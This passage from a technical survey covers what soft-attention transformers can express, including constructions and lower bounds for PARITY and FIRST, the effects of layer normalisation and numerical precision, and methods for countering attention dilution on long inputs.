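| Weight in the odd head | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Weight in the even head | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The odd head returns 0.0596 × 0.25, or about 0.015, and the even head returns 0.4404 × 0.25, or about 0.110. The difference is −0.095, which agrees with the formula. This output gives "odd" a probability of 0.476, so the model correctly rejects the string. Changing the last bit to 0 leaves a single 1, moves the marker to position 1 and changes the output to +0.095.

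On longer strings the signs stay right, but the numbers shrink quickly:

| n | Size of the output | Probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.524 | 0.933 bits |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.50004 | 0.99989 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.5000004 | 0.999999 bits |

If n is odd, there is one more even position than odd, so the two heads no longer mirror each other and the output is a little farther from zero for odd counts than for even ones. On strings of four bits, it is 0.075 if the count is odd and −0.050 if it is even. The sign is still correct at every length.

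### Two factors of 1/n

For even n, flipping one bit changes the output by 4 tanh(c)/n², which is well within Hahn's bound of order 1/n. One factor of 1/n comes from the marker, whose height is the gap between neighbouring values of k/n. The other comes from the second layer, where the marked position shares each head's attention with all the other positions.

Raising c hardly helps, because however large c is, the odd head still spreads its attention over all the odd positions, about n/2 of them. When n is even, the output never exceeds 2/n². The average-hard-attention construction described earlier avoids this loss because its second head attends only to position k.

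As with MAJORITY, multiplying s by a large constant before the output step only delays the decline. With a factor of four million, the right answer has a probability of 0.998 at n = 1,000 but only 0.5002 at n = 100,000.

### Restoring confidence with layer normalisation

The transformer so far has no layer normalisation. Adding it takes some care, because subtracting the mean could destroy the information in a vector. Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, which doubles the vectors to 18 entries and makes their mean zero, so normalisation only rescales them by a positive factor. The feedforward networks in this construction have no constant terms, so rescaling their input rescales their output by the same factor. In the second attention layer, this has the same effect as choosing a different positive c. Any positive c works, so normalisation doesn't change the transformer's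 decisions.

Layer normalisation can also make transformers confident. Chiang and Cholak prove (Proposition 2) that if a transformer using layer normalisation with ε = 0 recognises a language, then for any target loss above zero, another such transformer recognises the same language with a cross-entropy no higher than the target on every string.

The proof adds one more layer at the end. Its attention contributes nothing. Its feedforward network computes the negative of the whole vector, so that the skip connection cancels the old contents, and writes s and −s into the first two entries. Layer normalisation then receives a vector whose mean is zero and whose variance is 2s²/d, where d is the number of entries, and returns

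$$\frac{(s,\,-s,\,0,\,\dots,\,0)}{\sqrt{2s^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 0, the size of s cancels, so the first entry is √(d/2) if s is positive and −√(d/2) if s is negative. For d = 18, that is 3 or −3. If the output step doubles this entry, the right answer has a probability of 0.9975 and the loss is 0.004 bits, however long the string is. A large enough multiplier brings the loss as close to zero as one likes.

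Hahn's lemma does not cover this case, because normalisation with ε = 0 is not Lipschitz-continuous. This normalisation magnifies s about two million times when applied directly to the output of the basic construction at n = 1,000.

Any positive ε limits the magnification to 1/√ε, which restores Hahn's bound. While s²/9 is much larger than ε, the extra term makes little difference. Once s²/9 is much smaller, the denominator is nearly constant and the result shrinks in step with s. The next table applies the final normalisation alone to the outputs of the basic construction with c = 1, leaving out the rescaling in earlier layers:

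| n | Size of s | After normalisation, ε = 0 | After normalisation, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.095 | 3 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 3 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 3 | 0.0005 |

A smaller ε postpones the decline, but because s falls like 1/n², making ε ten thousand times smaller extends the useful range of lengths only tenfold.

Hahn and Rofin write that layer normalisation is what allows transformers to express PARITY, because it breaks the Lipschitz assumption. That is true if the output must not shrink towards zero as the input gets longer. If only the sign of the output counts, as it does for accuracy, the version without normalisation can already express PARITY.

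Setting one small constant to exactly zero thus changes whether the loss tends to its worst value or to nearly zero, even though the model's answers stay the same. Chiang and Cholak conclude that low cross-entropy is probably not a very useful measure of what a kind of network can express. This seems right about expressivity, though the loss still matters to anyone who samples the model's answers.

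### The constructions on a computer

Chiang and Cholak also implemented their transformers for PARITY and FIRST, using modified versions of the transformer code in PyTorch, a standard software library. Both transformers had perfect accuracy on strings with lengths drawn from 1 to 1,000.

Cross-entropy, computed over 1,000 random strings at each length tested, measures the model's confidence. Without layer normalisation, the cross-entropy quickly approaches 1 bit as the strings get longer. With normalisation and a positive ε, it is lower but still rises with length and tends to 1 bit. With normalisation and ε = 0, it does not change with length.

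The algebra had already shown that the solution works, and the test shows that it still works with ordinary rounding at these lengths. Rounding could have broken it, because at n = 1,000 the decision depends on a number of about 0.0000015. Since Chiang and Cholak set the parameters by hand, the test is no evidence about what a trained model would do.

### How many bits the solution needs

The proof treats all numbers as exact. On a computer, rounding eventually makes the output wrong, and it affects the final probability first. For an odd count, this probability exceeds ½ by roughly 0.38/n² when c = 1. In 32-bit floating point, the next number above ½ is about 0.00000006 higher, so once n passes about 3,600, the probability rounds to exactly ½ and the model rejects strings that it should accept. In standard 16-bit floating point, this happens once n reaches about 40.

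Checking the sign of s before the conversion avoids this failure, but it does not help the first layer, which has to distinguish k/n from (k+1)/n. Standard 16-bit floating point has only 1,024 different values from ½ up to 1. When n is above 2,048, that range contains more fractions k/n than floating-point values, so the fractions for some neighbouring counts round to the same value and no later layer can recover the parity.

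A fixed-point version needs about 2 log₂ n binary places to hold an output of order 1/n², or roughly 20 places for n = 1,000 and 40 for n = 1,000,000. Only the numbers the model computes need the extra places. Its parameters are small constants, such as 1, −2 and c, that stay the same at every length.

The earlier results on fixed precision imply that no other design can avoid this growth entirely. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this limit in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per number, transformers with soft or average hard attention remain within AC⁰. This holds even if the vectors grow polynomially in length with n and the input includes polynomially many filler symbols, which give the model extra room for parallel computation. If the precision instead grows with log n, transformers with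 these filler symbols can compute everything in TC⁰, including PARITY.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses parity as its example of a task that transformers cannot do at constant precision. It relies on a theorem by Håstad, which shows that AC⁰ circuits, which have constant depth and polynomial size, compute the parity of long random bit strings barely better than guessing. A transformer that rounds to a fixed precision is therefore close to chance on PARITY when the input is long enough.

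Layer normalisation with ε = 0 does not protect against rounding errors, because it enlarges them along with the signal. If rounding makes a tiny positive s negative, normalisation turns it into a fully confident wrong answer.

### An encoding that depends on the length

Even with exact numbers, the construction differs from deployed models in that its positional encoding, i/n, depends on the length of the input as well as on the position. Position 2 has the value 0.5 in a three-bit string and 0.002 in a string of 999 bits. Adding one symbol at the end changes the encoding of every position after the first.

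Chiang and Cholak admit that i/n is not a standard position encoding, but they call it reasonable and extremely easy to compute. Their other encoding, cos(iπ), is closer to the sine and cosine waves of the original transformer, although it repeats every 2 positions and the fastest of those waves repeats about every 6.3 positions.

The position encoding depends on n, but this doesn't give it the answer to parity, because a string's length doesn't determine whether it has an odd number of 1s. The encoding only puts positions on the same scale as the average k/n, so that the feedforward network can subtract one from the other. It could contain the answer to a question about n itself, such as whether the length is prime. Strobl and colleagues treat this dependence as milder than letting the parameters change with n, which would mean learning different transformers for different maximum lengths.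 Letting the number of parameters grow with n is a stronger dependence still.

However, the encoding i/n is poorly suited to models that generate text. Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that under a causal mask, most positions cannot access the input's length. The construction also needs every position to know the total number of 1s, but the mask hides any later 1s. On 0111, for example, the marker belongs at position 3, but only two of the three 1s are visible from there.

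Soft attention can compute parity without either problem. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes the dependence on length but needs a third layer, and a later construction with four layers also works under a causal mask. However, Chiang and Cholak tried and failed to train a transformer to compute parity, even with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as in their own solution.

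## How many layers does parity need?

Soft attention needs at least two layers to compute PARITY. Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that does it, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved in 2026 that one layer is not enough. Kozachinskiy and Steifer had listed the one-layer question as open a year earlier.

In the proof, the one-layer model can use exact numbers and any function of i and n as its positional encoding, and a correct answer counts however low the model's confidence. But the number of heads, the length of the vectors and the feedforward network must stay the same for every input length.

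### Why one layer is not enough

With a single layer, only the attention at the last position affects the output. Suppose that the last bit is 0, so that the query there is fixed. (The same argument covers the case where it is 1.) The score of position i then depends only on the bit $x_i$. Write $u_i$ for the exponential of the score if the bit is 0, and $w_i$ if it is 1. In both cases, the exponential equals

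$$u_i + (w_i - u_i)\,x_i$$

which is a polynomial of degree 1. A head divides a weighted sum of values by the sum of these exponentials, and both sums have degree 1 in the bits. Each entry of the head's result is therefore a ratio of two degree-1 polynomials. For example, if every 1 has weight 3, every 0 has weight 1 and the values are the bits themselves, the head returns 3k/(n + 2k), where k is the number of 1s.

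The feedforward network and the output step then turn these ratios into a decision. Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe this part of the model with a logical formula about real numbers, built from addition, multiplication, comparison and phrases such as "there is a number y". For instance, the step y = max(0, x) becomes "if x < 0 then y = 0, and otherwise y = x". Tarski and Seidenberg proved that any such formula has an equivalent one without "there is" or "for all". For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c < 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c > 0, which does not contain x.

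After this step, the model's answer depends only on whether each polynomial in a certain set, evaluated on the bits, is positive, negative or zero. The number of polynomials and their degree do not grow with n, because the same formula describes the model at every length and only the coefficients change.

We can find these polynomials directly for a small model with two heads, a feedforward network with ten hidden units, and a single output number. The input to each unit is a sum of ratios with two different denominators, plus a constant. Multiplying it by both denominators, which are positive, gives a polynomial of degree 2 with the same sign. The signs of these ten polynomials determine which units are active. For each of the 1,024 possible patterns of active units, one more polynomial of degree 2 has the same sign as the output. So the signs of 1,034 polynomials are enough to determine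 the sign of the output at any input length.

A theorem by Kane limits the average sensitivity of each test. If the sign of a degree-d polynomial determines a yes-or-no function of n bits, the function's average sensitivity is at most √n times a power of log n, with constants that depend only on d. (A polynomial that is zero on some strings requires two tests, one that shifts it slightly up and one that shifts it slightly down.) Flipping a bit can change the model's answer only if it changes the result of at least one test. The model's average sensitivity is therefore at most the sum of the tests' average sensitivities, which is still at most √n times a power of log n. PARITY has average sensitivity n, so the model must fail on long enough strings.

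The model must fail even on typical strings. Flipping a bit always changes the parity, so if the model's answer stays the same, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. Suppose the model's average sensitivity is 10% of n. Then 90% of all pairs of strings that differ in one bit contain exactly one error, so the accuracy on random strings is at most 55%. This limit falls towards 50% as n grows.

Layer normalisation would not help a one-layer model, even with ε = 0. It only adds division and square roots, which polynomial equations can also describe.

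### MAJORITY and the older methods

The upper bound on average sensitivity is nearly as low as possible, because a single head can compute MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity is of order √n.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues explain why two earlier methods for proving that one layer is too few do not work for PARITY. One method divides the input between two people, Alice and Bob. If the model's numbers have about log n bits, Alice can add up the attention weights and weighted values for her part and send Bob the totals in a short message. One layer is therefore too weak for any task that requires Alice and Bob to exchange a lot of information. Yang and colleagues cite such arguments for the claim that a one-layer transformer of fixed size cannot recognise Dyck languages. For PARITY, however, Alice only has to send one bit, the parity of her part.

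The other method also works for exact numbers. Each setting of Bob's bits selects a function of Alice's bits, and the method measures how varied these functions are. For PARITY there are only two, parity and its opposite. Both methods detect tasks that link the two parts of the input in complicated ways, but the link in PARITY is the simplest possible.

### What a single layer would need

One layer is enough if the feedforward network may grow with the input, as Hsu (2026) notes in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*. A head can compute the fraction k/n of ones in the input, and a network with about n units can then compute a zigzag function that is high at odd multiples of 1/n and low at even multiples.

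Hsu also proved how much growth is necessary. If a ratio of polynomials of degree at most p processes the combined output of h heads, computing PARITY requires

$$h \cdot p \ge \frac{n}{4}$$

With a linear output step, p is 1, so strings of 1,000 bits require at least 250 heads. For feedforward networks with a fixed number ℓ of layers, each with at most m units, the product $h\,m^{\ell}$ has to grow almost in proportion to n. This second bound assumes that the network's numbers stay within fixed limits and that the margin shrinks no faster than some power of n.

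A single attention layer with no feedforward network needs exactly n heads to compute the parity of n bits. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved this in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, for vectors of any length and numbers of any precision. To show that fewer heads fail, they take a model with H heads and H + 1 input bits, plus a fixed symbol at the output position. Multiplying the output by the denominators of all H heads gives a polynomial F with the same sign. Each term of F is a product of H factors that each depend on at most one bit, so every term leaves out at least one bit. They then sum F over all strings with an even number of 1s and subtract its sum over all strings with an odd number. Flipping the bit that a term leaves out does not change the term but moves it from one sum to the other, so every term cancels and the difference is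 0. If the sign of F always matched the parity, the difference could not be 0.

With n heads, the output can change sign each time k increases by one. For two bits, suppose the total weights in the two heads are k + 1 and k + 2. A suitable choice of values and threshold gives the output

$$1 + \frac{3.75}{k+1} - \frac{8.75}{k+2}$$

For k = 0, 1 and 2, this is about 0.375, −0.042 and 0.063, so it is positive exactly when k is even.

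Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) obtained the same count of n heads in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*. For any task that depends only on the number of 1s, the number of heads required is the number of times the answer changes as the number of 1s rises from 0 to n, so MAJORITY needs one head and PARITY needs n. Their question came from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, in which parity was hard to read from the output of any single head but easy to read from all the heads combined. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the paper's main theorems in about 9.5 hours, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

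Adding a second layer greatly reduces the number of heads needed to compute parity. The two-layer model by Chiang and Cholak needs at most two heads per layer, however long the string is.

### Removing the unrealistic parts

The two-layer constructions have features that deployed models lack, such as Chiang and Cholak's length-dependent encoding i/n. Kozachinskiy and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with another two-layer construction, which works under a causal mask and needs no positional encoding apart from a start token. But it requires average hard attention and layer normalisation with ε = 0.

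The layer-norm hash, one of the tools Yang and colleagues describe, shows what these two features can do. With ε = 0, layer normalisation maps (k/n, 1/n, −k/n, −1/n) and (k, 1, −k, −1) to the same vector, which removes the division by n. If each position i holds the normalised vector for i, its dot product with the vector for k is highest at i = k. The lead over neighbouring positions shrinks as k increases, which does not matter for hard attention but makes soft attention spread its weight.

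Kozachinskiy and Steifer kept soft attention and removed the dependence on length by adding a third layer. Their model can compute any function f(n) of the input length by averaging a positional encoding that depends only on i:

$$p(1) = f(1), \qquad p(i) = i\,f(i) - (i-1)\,f(i-1)$$

The first n values add up to n f(n), so their average is f(n). For f(n) = n², the encoding starts with 1, 7 and 19, whose average is 9. In the last layer, the model multiplies its scores by a large f(n) so that nearly all the attention goes to position k. The proof does not specify how large f(n) must be, but its inequalities imply that growth of order n² log n is sufficient. Like Chiang and Cholak's model, this one does not work under a causal mask, because every position needs the total count of 1s.

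### The four-layer construction

In the construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, only the last position needs to attend to the others. Every other position contributes just its own bit and positional encoding, so the construction works with a causal mask. If k is at least 1 and at most cn, where c is a small constant, the model finds position k in three layers.

1. A head gives every 1 a weight of 1 and every 0 a weight of α/n, where α is a small constant. To do this, it lowers the scores of the 0s by ln n, a number in the positional encoding of the last position. The head returns

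$$\frac{k}{k + \frac{\alpha}{n}(n-k)} = \frac{1}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

2. The next layer has to combine this result with a factor of about $n^{10}$, which will later focus the attention. A feedforward network of this kind cannot multiply two varying numbers exactly, so the model uses attention. It sets γ = 10/(1 + ρ) and averages the numbers $i^{10}$ with weights proportional to $i^{\gamma}$. The average is close to

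$$n^{10} \cdot \frac{\gamma + 1}{\gamma + 11}$$

3. In the third of these layers, the score of position i is close to the following expression, apart from a term that is the same for all positions:

$$-n^{10}\left(\frac{a}{k} - \frac{a}{i}\right)^2$$

Here a is a constant, and the score is highest at i = k. The values are $(-1)^i$, so the head returns a number close to 1 if k is even and close to −1 if k is odd.

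The model compares 1/k with 1/i, not k/n with i/n, so the other positions do not need the length. The mask also does no harm, because the difference is squared. Expanding the square gives one part that depends only on k, which is the same for all positions and has no effect on softmax. Each remaining part is a product of a value available at the last position and a value available at position i, and attention scores are sums of such products. Kozachinskiy and Steifer had used an absolute value instead, which does not separate into such products.

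If n = 1,000 and k = 100, and we leave out the constant a, then without the factor $n^{10}$ position 101 would score only about $10^{-8}$ below position 100, so softmax would give them almost the same weight. The factor raises the gap to about $10^{22}$. In general, the gap is at least of order $n^6$, so the total weight on all the wrong positions quickly becomes negligible as n grows.

The remaining problem is that k may be 0 or larger than cn. If there are no 1s, there is no position k to find, and if there are too many, the error in the second step can exceed the small difference between 1/k and 1/(k + 1). The model therefore begins with an extra layer that splits the input into M strings, where M is a fixed even number greater than 2/c. For string r, this layer keeps the bits at positions that leave remainder r when divided by M, replaces the others with 0s, and then adds a 1 at position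 r + 1. Each string has at least one 1 and at most 1 + n/M, which is below cn for long inputs.

For the input 10110111 and M = 4, which is smaller than the proof would allow, the strings for r = 0, 1, 2 and 3 contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 ones. Two of these counts are odd, so the total is even. The four additional 1s do not change the parity, so the original string must also have an even number of 1s. This is correct, because it has six.

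The model computes the parities of all M strings at the same time, with a separate head for each. The last feedforward network then checks whether an even number of the M results are close to −1. Because M does not depend on n, this network has a fixed size, and the gap between its outputs for "even" and "odd" does not shrink as n grows.

The extra layer does not use attention. It is needed only because the split depends on the combination of symbol and position, while a standard transformer adds the positional encoding to the symbol's vector. If the starting vectors could depend jointly on symbol and position, the other three layers would be enough.

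### How the output avoids shrinking

Hahn's bound of order 1/n assumes that positional encodings are bounded. The encoding in the four-layer construction includes ln i and $i^{10}$, so attention scores can grow without limit and one position can receive nearly all the weight at any input length. Changing one bit moves one head's attention to a neighbouring position and switches its result between about 1 and −1. The bound's other assumptions still hold, since the parameters are the same at every length and the model has no layer normalisation.

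Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that the encoding grows only polynomially, and they say this makes the model implementable for inputs of practical length. But it still grows fast. As written, $i^{10}$ exceeds the largest number in standard 16-bit floating point at position 4, and the largest in 32-bit soon after position 7,100. Steifer also says that recent soft-attention constructions for parity depend on fast-growing positional encodings.

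| Construction | Layers | Attention | Positional encoding | Layer normalisation | Works with a causal mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, 2022 | 2 | Soft | i/n and cos(iπ), so it depends on length | Optional | No |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025 | 3 | Soft | Depends only on i, no growth rate stated | None | No |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | Average hard | None, only a start token | Required, with ε = 0 | Yes |
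| Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | Soft | Depends only on i, grows polynomially | None | Yes |

### Two or three layers?

One layer is too few for PARITY and four are enough under realistic conditions, meaning soft attention, a causal mask, an encoding that does not depend on length, and no layer normalisation with ε = 0. These results do not determine whether two or three layers are enough. Without the mask, three are enough, so only the two-layer case is undecided.

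The one-layer proof does not extend to two layers. It relies on each attention weight, before division by the total, taking only two values, one for each possible bit. In a second layer, the scores depend on vectors that already combine many bits, so their exponentials can take a huge number of values. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem does not apply to formulas containing exponentials of varying numbers.

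## What keeps soft attention focused as the input grows?

Suppose one position's attention score is g higher than the scores of the other n − 1 positions, which are all equal. Softmax gives that position a weight of

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

which reaches ½ when g = ln(n − 1). The required lead is about 6.9 for 1,000 positions and 13.8 for a million, and each tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3. With a fixed lead, the weight eventually falls like 1/n. This is dilution, which some papers call dispersion or attention fading.

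Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in two language models reading a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B the gap ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads and averaged 5.69. In the best case, where every other position has the lowest score, a head with the average gap can keep half its weight on one position for inputs of at most about 300 tokens, and only 7% at 4,000 tokens. A head with a gap of 14.78 could in principle keep half its weight on one position up to about 2.6 million tokens, so dilution can affect heads in the same model at very different lengths.

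### How the right position gets outvoted

The earlier two-layer construction for FIRST relies on the other positions contributing exactly zero, and Chiang and Cholak doubt that training would find this solution. Symbol vectors start with random values in every entry, and skip connections carry these values through every layer, so exact zeros are unlikely.

They therefore consider a one-layer model in which every position contributes. A 1 has the value ½, and a 0 or the marker at the output position has the value −½. The first bit $x_1$ has a score of c and every other position a score of 0. With k ones and n positions, including the marker, the output is

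$$z = \frac{(e^c - 1)\left(x_1 - \frac{1}{2}\right) + \left(k - \frac{n}{2}\right)}{e^c + n - 1}$$

This is a vote in which the first bit has $e^c$ votes and every other position has one. With c = 5 and n = 200, the first bit has about 148 votes and the other positions have 199 in total, so the model gives the wrong answer when the string is a 1 followed by 0s. The model needs c > ln(n − 1) to be right on every string, which is again the condition for the first bit to hold more than half the weight.

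On random strings, most of the other votes cancel. Among 998 random bits, the numbers of 1s and 0s typically differ by about 30. If c is just large enough for n = 10, the first bit counts for about 9 votes, and at n = 1,000 the model is right about 60% of the time. If c is just large enough for n = 100, the model is almost always right on random strings of 1,000 symbols, though it can still be wrong on an unbalanced string.

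Chiang and Cholak's trained transformers behaved much like this. The researchers trained them on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300, tested them at length 1,000 and averaged the results over 20 runs. Accuracy at length 1,000 was imperfect, and after training on strings of length 10, it was hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less weight the first position received at test time.

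### Multiplying the scores by log n

They multiply every attention score by log n. In the one-layer model, this gives the first bit a weight of $n^c$ before normalization, against a total of n − 1 for the other bits. With c = 1, the first bit's weight is n, which is enough for the model to answer correctly on every string, though only by a narrow margin on the most unbalanced ones. With c = 2, the first bit holds 99.9% of the total weight at n = 1,000, and its share rises with n.

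In the two-layer construction, the same scaling keeps the output more than ¼ away from the threshold at every length, so a large enough multiplier at the output step can make the cross-entropy arbitrarily low. Hahn's limit no longer applies, because it assumes unscaled scores. With scaling, transformers trained at each of the four lengths reached perfect accuracy and cross-entropy on FIRST at length 1,000. Scaling does not help with PARITY, where focusing on one position is not enough.

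Chiang and Cholak also tested scaling on English-to-Vietnamese translation, training on sentences of at most 20 tokens and testing on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4, a statistically significant gain. When the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, scaling made no significant difference (32.5 with, 32.6 without). The first experiment also used less training data, so comparing 11.4 with 32.6 does not isolate the effect of length. Still, the one-point gain suggests that dilution is only a small part of what makes longer sentences hard.

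### Imitating hard attention

Some tasks need a head to select a position exactly, as unique hard attention does. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* works out how much scaling this takes. It divides the scores by a temperature τ, so multiplying by log n corresponds to τ = 1/log n. The gap γ is the lead of the highest score over the next highest. If one position has the top score alone, the other positions together hold at most

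$$(n-1)\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}$$

of the weight. When the gap does not shrink with n, scaling in proportion to log n can therefore be enough.

Breaking ties requires more scaling, because it relies on a small bonus that depends on position. A bonus of j/(2n) at position j stays below a fixed limit, but it has to rise at each of n positions, so the bonuses at neighbouring positions differ by only 1/(2n). To widen that gap to a fixed size, the scores must be multiplied by a factor of order n.

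Reading the previous bit is a simple example. The construction uses a causal mask, τ = 1/n and positional encodings that contain i/n and $(-1)^i$:

1. One head looks for the nearest even position. After division by τ, its score for position j is 3n + 3j if j is even and −3n + 3j if j is odd. A second head reverses the signs and looks for the nearest odd position.
2. At an odd position i, the feedforward network uses the first head, because the nearest even position is i − 1. At an even position it uses the second.
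3. Position i − 1 leads the next candidate, i − 3, by 6. Its weight is therefore above 0.997 at every length.
4. The feedforward network turns results of at most ¼ into 0 and results of at least ¾ into 1. It also outputs 0 at position 1, which has no previous bit.

With five bits, for example, the first head's scores at position 5 are −12, 21, −6, 27 and 0, so nearly all the weight goes to position 4. Step 4 rounds away the remaining error, which would otherwise build up over many layers. The rounding is gradual between ¼ and ¾ and therefore Lipschitz-continuous, so only the temperature violates the assumptions of Hahn's lemma.

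A similar construction computes the "since" operator. Together, the two let soft attention imitate any masked hard-attention transformer that has no positional encodings. One can also enlarge the queries instead of lowering the temperature, by including the input length n in the positional encoding. The final length is not available while a model is generating text, so the version for generation uses the bonus −1/j and multiplies the scores at position i by a factor of order i².

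These scores soon become too large for ordinary number formats to store precisely. In step 1, they approach 6n near the end of the string. Standard 16-bit floating point rounds numbers above 8,192 to multiples of 8, so a lead of 6 can disappear once n passes about 1,400.

Average hard attention is harder to imitate because its averages can take many different values, which rounding cannot restore. But soft attention with the same parameters can approximate it to within any error that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n. If the vectors grow at most polynomially and the gap is $1/n^k$, multiplying the scores by a factor of order $n^k \log n$ is enough. The earlier construction that turns the number of 1s into a position has a gap of about 1/n², so for 1,000 bits the scores must be multiplied by about 7 million, times a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

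### Changing the temperature of a trained model

Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head model to find the largest item in a set of at most 16 and report one of its features. On larger sets, the head's attention weights spread out and accuracy fell. Setting the temperature to zero would turn this into hard attention, with all the weight on the highest-scoring item, but that item is sometimes the wrong one, and the head would then ignore the right one.

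They instead adjust the temperature to the head's own weights. The method measures how spread out the weights are, using their entropy, and a fitted polynomial converts this into a temperature of at most 1. It does not change any learned parameters. Accuracy, averaged over ten runs, improved slightly:

| Number of items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
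| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The largest gain is 3.9 points at 1,024 items, where accuracy has already dropped by more than 40 points. The method also computes softmax twice.

Adding the same formula to a trained Gemma 2B did not work well on CLRS-Text, a set of 30 algorithmic tasks written as text. Numbers in these tasks often span several tokens, so a head may need to attend to more than one token. Using adaptive temperature during fine-tuning as well gave better results than ordinary softmax on nearly all the tasks. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose inputs take up much of the context window.

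### Building the scaling into training

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies the scores by s log n, where each head learns its own s. This is the same as replacing e with n in the softmax formula:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{n^{s\,z_j}}{n^{s\,z_1} + \cdots + n^{s\,z_n}}$$

where $z_j$ is the unscaled score of position j. If the top score leads the second by more than 1/s, the top weight approaches 1 as n grows. If all the scores lie within 1/s of one another, the top weight approaches 0, so a head can still average widely.

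In one of Nakanishi's examples, s is 0.43, one position has a score of 3 and the rest have −2. The lead of 5 is above 1/s, which is about 2.3, and the weights of the top position are:

| n | Ordinary softmax | Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.9996 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.999998 |

Nakanishi trained language models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Scalable-Softmax added only 144 parameters, one per head, and lowered the training loss by about 0.008. Its loss also stayed below that of ordinary softmax on contexts up to about ten times the training length. In a retrieval test, the models had to recall a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The model with Scalable-Softmax still did so fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, whereas the standard model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, the standard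 model's heads gave almost no attention to the number.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of dilution. Before the long-context tests, Nakanishi multiplied a constant in the models' rotary positional encoding by 50, without further training. This hurt the standard model even on short contexts, so some of Scalable-Softmax's advantage comes from being less sensitive to that change. In separate experiments in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), Scalable-Softmax also improved the retrieval of a hidden passkey from long contexts with almost all the positional encodings tested, though the choice of encoding still mattered.

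Training loss is a poor guide to whether a model will stay focused on long inputs. Adding a learned constant to Scalable-Softmax's factor s log n gave the lowest training loss but worse results on long contexts. Fixing s at 1 barely affected the loss but noticeably weakened retrieval. Switching a model to Scalable-Softmax after training raised its loss on short contexts. A model switched for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps nearly matched the loss of one that had used Scalable-Softmax throughout, but its retrieval was still far worse.

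### Giving some positions no weight

Sparse alternatives to softmax can set weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax, introduced by Martins and Astudillo in 2016, subtracts a threshold t from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\alpha_j = \max(0,\; s_j - t)$$

with t chosen so that the weights sum to one. Scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 give t = 1.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A position that leads all others by at least 1 receives the whole weight, however many others there are. If many scores lie close to the top, however, the weight still spreads over them.

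*TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, notes that alternatives to softmax need special implementations that do not work with FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention efficiently. Multiplying the scores by log n avoids this problem because it only rescales the queries.

Veličković and colleagues discuss other ways to avoid dilution. Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, so the weights don't have to sum to one, but this makes it harder to rank positions against one another. Restricting attention to nearby positions limits how many positions share the weight. The Differential Transformer subtracts one set of softmax weights from another, but the subtraction may come too late if both sets are already diluted. Veličković and colleagues give no long-context measurements for these designs and note that none has been as successful at large scale as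 the standard transformer.

### How fast should the scores grow?

Theoretical papers disagree about the right rate because they make different assumptions about the scores. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, study vectors of length 1 in which every pair has the same dot product ρ. If the scores are these dot products multiplied by β, each position's score for itself leads the others by (1 − ρ)β. The critical value is

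$$\beta = \frac{\log n}{1-\rho}$$

where each position keeps about half its weight on itself.

In a layer with ρ = 0.5 and no skip connections, the result depends on which multiple of log n is used for β. Below the critical multiple, the outputs, rescaled to length 1, all approach the same vector as n grows, so their dot products approach 1. At the critical multiple, the dot products approach 0.8. Above it, each position attends only to itself and the dot products stay at 0.5. Too much scaling is therefore also harmful, because it stops positions from exchanging information.

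Chen and colleagues also show that β should grow only like √(log n) if the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest of n such scores is typically about √(2 log n) above the average, and because this gap already grows with n, β can grow more slowly.

Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, instead assume that the keys are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. As n grows, more keys fall close to the query, and softmax has to distinguish ever smaller differences between them. The critical scaling is then

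$$\beta \propto n^{2/(d-1)}$$

In three dimensions this is proportional to n. In 65 dimensions it is proportional to $n^{1/32}$, which is only about 1.5 at a million positions. Below the critical rate, every weight tends to zero, so the head loses focus on any single position. But as long as β keeps growing, it still averages over keys close to the query, and so still uses content.

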